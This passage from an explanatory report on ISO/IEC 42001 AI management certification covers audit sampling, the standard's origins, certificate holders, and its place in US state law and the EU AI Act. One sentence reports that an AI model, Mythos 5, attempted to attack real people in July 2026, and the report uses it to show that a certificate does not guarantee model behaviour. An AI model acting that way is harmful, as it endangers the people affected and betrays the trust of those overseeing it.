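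An external auditor from a certification body compares all this with the requirements, usually by sampling. If the bank has 12 AI systems in scope and the auditor looks closely at three, a single faulty system has a 25% chance of being in the sample. Even then, the auditor mostly reads the system's records and does not retest it.

A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year in between. If the two surveillance audits each examine three different systems, the chance that an auditor has examined the faulty model rises to 75%.

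The bank would receive a certificate like the one issued to Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen. Auditdata had its last on-site audit on 2 April and a favourable decision a week later, with surveillance due within a year. The certificate covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work, and refers to a dated version of its statement of applicability. It does not authorise the labelling of products, so the company cannot put it on its software as a mark of safety.

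### Where the wording came from

ISO gives all its newer management standards a harmonised structure, with the same clause numbers, headings and core definitions, and much of the same text. ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, both use it. This is convenient for companies. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reported that a technology group on the island obtained its AI and security certificates through one combined audit. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that a company with a security management system can add an AI management system with minimal effort.

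*CORTEX* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as drawing on the security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, while *LAAF* (2026) calls the two siblings under a common template. *LAAF* is right about the clauses. But the template has no statement of applicability, and ISO/IEC 27001 had required one for years, along with the comparison against an annex of controls, so the AI standard seems to have taken this part from the security standard.

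The assigned duties, written records, internal audits and top-management reviews in ISO/IEC 42001 resemble KPMG's or McKinsey's advice, but they were already standard in ISO management systems, and familiar to accountants, before either firm wrote about AI. The resemblance comes more from earlier management practice that both the standard and the AI guides drew on than from any borrowing from the guides.

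The AI-specific parts came from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the two standards bodies. In 2020 the committee published a technical report on trustworthiness (ISO/IEC TR 24028), which surveyed threats to AI systems and ways to earn trust in them, including transparency and explainability. Guidance for boards followed in 2022 (ISO/IEC 38507), then guidance on managing AI risk in 2023 (ISO/IEC 23894), which adapts ISO 31000.

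ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to the 2022 guidance for writing an AI policy, and to both later texts for deciding how much risk to take, so the influence of those texts is documented. The link to the 2020 report is weaker. The same committee produced the report and the standard, and they share much of their vocabulary, but the standard's clauses on policy and risk do not cite the report.

The clause on context cites the NIST framework in a note on the roles people have in a system's life. This is also documented influence, though narrow. Some of the enterprise literature's ideas may have reached the standard through NIST, which had taken a few of them from companies' letters.

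The public record ends there. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), went to a vote between 6 October and 1 December 2023. National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes, and the committee keeps most working drafts and comments private. With NIST, anyone can read Accenture's letter and then find "human baseline" as a heading in NIST's next version. If a KPMG employee had proposed a control to SC 42 word for word, outsiders would have no way of knowing.

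### Six topics compared

| Topic | In ISO/IEC 42001 | Similar earlier advice | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Top management assigns duties, and the company determines its role | An accountable owner for each model | Documented for NIST and ISO/IEC 38507, parallel with consultancies |
| Data quality | A group of controls on data | McKinsey's minimum standards for data | Documented for SC 42's data-quality series, parallel with McKinsey |
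| Records | Documents required throughout | The development log at McKinsey's European bank | Documented for the shared template, parallel with McKinsey |
| Suppliers | A group of controls on third parties | Bank supervisors' rules on purchased models | Parallel |
| Impact assessment | A required process and a group of controls | The social impact review in Google researchers' audit procedure | Parallel |
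| Human oversight | No group of its own | Singapore's grid, the European expert group's guidelines | Parallel |

The row on human oversight is the most surprising, because the earlier texts relied on oversight so much. A company would normally deal with it under the standard's controls on use. The standard has no equivalent of Singapore's grid for determining when a person has to approve a decision, so the company settles this through its own risk assessment.

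The closest match with KPMG is in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, which gives three reasons why AI may need special management: it can make decisions in ways nobody can explain, its logic comes from data instead of human programmers, and some systems change their behaviour as they continue to learn. In 2019, Sokalski and colleagues had drawn the same three contrasts with older software. The similarity doesn't show that the standard borrowed from KPMG, because almost any description of machine learning from those years would have included these contrasts.

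The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 also suggests different safeguards where AI raises concerns that the traditional way of doing the task did not. This resembles the human baseline that Accenture urged on NIST. The standard cites NIST on roles but not on this point, so this resemblance also counts as a parallel.

Influence in the other direction, from the standard to KPMG, is much easier to see. By 2025 KPMG was describing the standard to clients in terms it had used for its own framework. The Swiss firm's guide, *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025), has "trust, transparency and control" in its subtitle. KPMG's international organisation obtained a certificate that December, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *KPMG International becomes first Big Four international entity to attain ISO 42001* (2026). When the Canadian firm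 followed in August 2026, it said the experience had given it insights to share with clients (KPMG Canada, 2026). The standard gave KPMG a better product than its own four trust anchors, because clients can show an ISO certificate to their own customers.

### What the certificate proves

A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a documented process for finding and treating AI risks, and that an outsider has audited it. It does not certify that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about machines that act in the physical world and tries out an additional safety diagnosis on a documented Cruise robotaxi incident.

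Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026). Such a certificate describes how a company handles its risks and does not predict or guarantee how a model will behave. The attempt by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to attack real people in July 2026 therefore did not make the certificate false.

Some holders encourage that misunderstanding. Aventra, a Malaysian technology company, announced in October 2026 that its certified framework allowed clients to "entirely bypass" months of vendor review. A careful client might reasonably skip the questions about whether Aventra has an AI policy, but it would still have to test the product on its own data.

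*CORTEX* also criticizes the standard for having no classification of the ways AI fails and no method for scoring a system's risk, so the hypothetical bank would have to get both elsewhere.

The people who make and sell standards mostly accept the description but deny that it is a fault. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a way to manage AI across a whole organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the standard for certification bodies itself states that a certificate has limits. A good argument for this approach is that a company may change its models every few months, so a safety test of one model is soon worth little, while a habit of testing each new model remains useful.

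That defence works only if the company does test and someone checks that the tests are any good. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to plan how it will evaluate whether its actions against risk are effective. An auditor could therefore ask the bank what share of the model's errors its reviewers catch, and refuse to accept a staff training record as an answer. The clause does not set a minimum share.

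### The certifiers and the companion standards

For 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, certification bodies sold certificates without a standard for how to audit an AI management system. That standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025. ISO/IEC (2025) presents it as a set of additions to the general rules for certification bodies. ISO says the additions are there because auditors need specialised knowledge of subjects such as data quality and ethics.

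National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The American body approved Schellman in September 2024, and by March 2026 BSI, the British standards organisation, had approval from the American, British and Dutch bodies. These dates come from *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a study by Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on suppliers' AI claims. Accreditors judged the early certifiers by older, more general requirements. A buyer therefore has reason to ask when a certificate was issued and by whom, though Tesseract Academy does not call the early ones worthless.

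It advises buyers to request the certificate number, the date the certifier was accredited for this standard, and the statement of applicability. The last is the most informative, because without it a buyer cannot tell which of the 38 controls the supplier left out.

The study's title refers to a table NIST published to match its framework with ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy counted 281 matches, of which 202 point to the guidance in Annex B, 79 to the main clauses and none to the controls in Annex A. The two annexes use corresponding numbers, so the missing Annex A matches are mostly an inconvenience. NIST also based the table on the final draft rather than the published standard. A company using both texts has to do some of the matching itself.

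The other companion, ISO/IEC 42005, also dates from 2025 and gives a method for assessing how one system affects people, society and the environment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that no company can be certified to it because it is guidance. This is a pity, because it deals with individual systems, which is where the makers of the hospital algorithm went wrong. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 must have some process for assessing impact, but it need not use this one.

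### How many organisations hold one?

Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Aventra put the number at fewer than 400 worldwide in its October 2026 press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), but it gave no source and had an interest in the number being small. Tesseract Academy found that the main international database does not let users list certificates by issuing body, so outsiders cannot easily check.

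If Aventra's estimate is roughly right, few organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Global STD (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 in ISO's survey for 2024, more than 240 for every organisation in Aventra's estimate. But in a BSI survey, 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*. BSI sells certification to the standard, and "taking steps" can involve very little work.

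Certificate holders include Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, KPMG, the Australian law firm Clayton Utz (So, *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first*, 2026) and a government body, the Saudi standards organisation (BSI, *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification*, 2026). Many sell technology or advice to other organisations. That fits the certificate's commercial use, reassuring customers, better than it fits the risk of harm. A bank deciding a million loan applications could do far more harm than most of these holders, but its borrowers seldom ask whether it is certified.

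### The two standards in law

American states have begun to give the voluntary standards some legal force. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for a company's risk programme, and a company that followed either one could use that as part of a defence. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before its duties took effect, so it shows more about what lawmakers hoped the standards could do than about how a court would use them.

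Texas went further in practice. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard is an obvious candidate. It might even be easier to rely on than the NIST profile the Act does name, because NIST issues no certificate and a company citing its profile has to assemble its own proof.

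The European Union decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for its AI Act. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the law unless the authorities show otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

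Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had set out the objection in 2024. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, they argued that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. They also wanted requirements for products as well as organisations.

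The first part is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which does require an organisation to assess the consequences for individuals and societies. But the researchers found a real weakness in the order of the steps. Under the standard, an organisation first identifies risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, and only then assesses their consequences. If the invented bank's objective is to cut defaults to 5%, a model that refuses too many sound applicants does not threaten that objective, so the bank may never list it as a risk. The separate impact assessment could still catch the problem if the bank does it seriously.

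For quality management, the replacement is EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that wrote it, announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, can use it to show that they meet the Act's quality management requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amending law that took effect in July gave them more time by postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

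ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, but it is not a harmonised standard for the Act. The European standards bodies approved it unchanged in March 2026, and national bodies from Austria to Türkiye had until September to adopt it. A company that already holds the certificate will have done much of the work that EN 18286 requires, but the certificate does not shift the burden of proof if a regulator questions the company's hiring tool.
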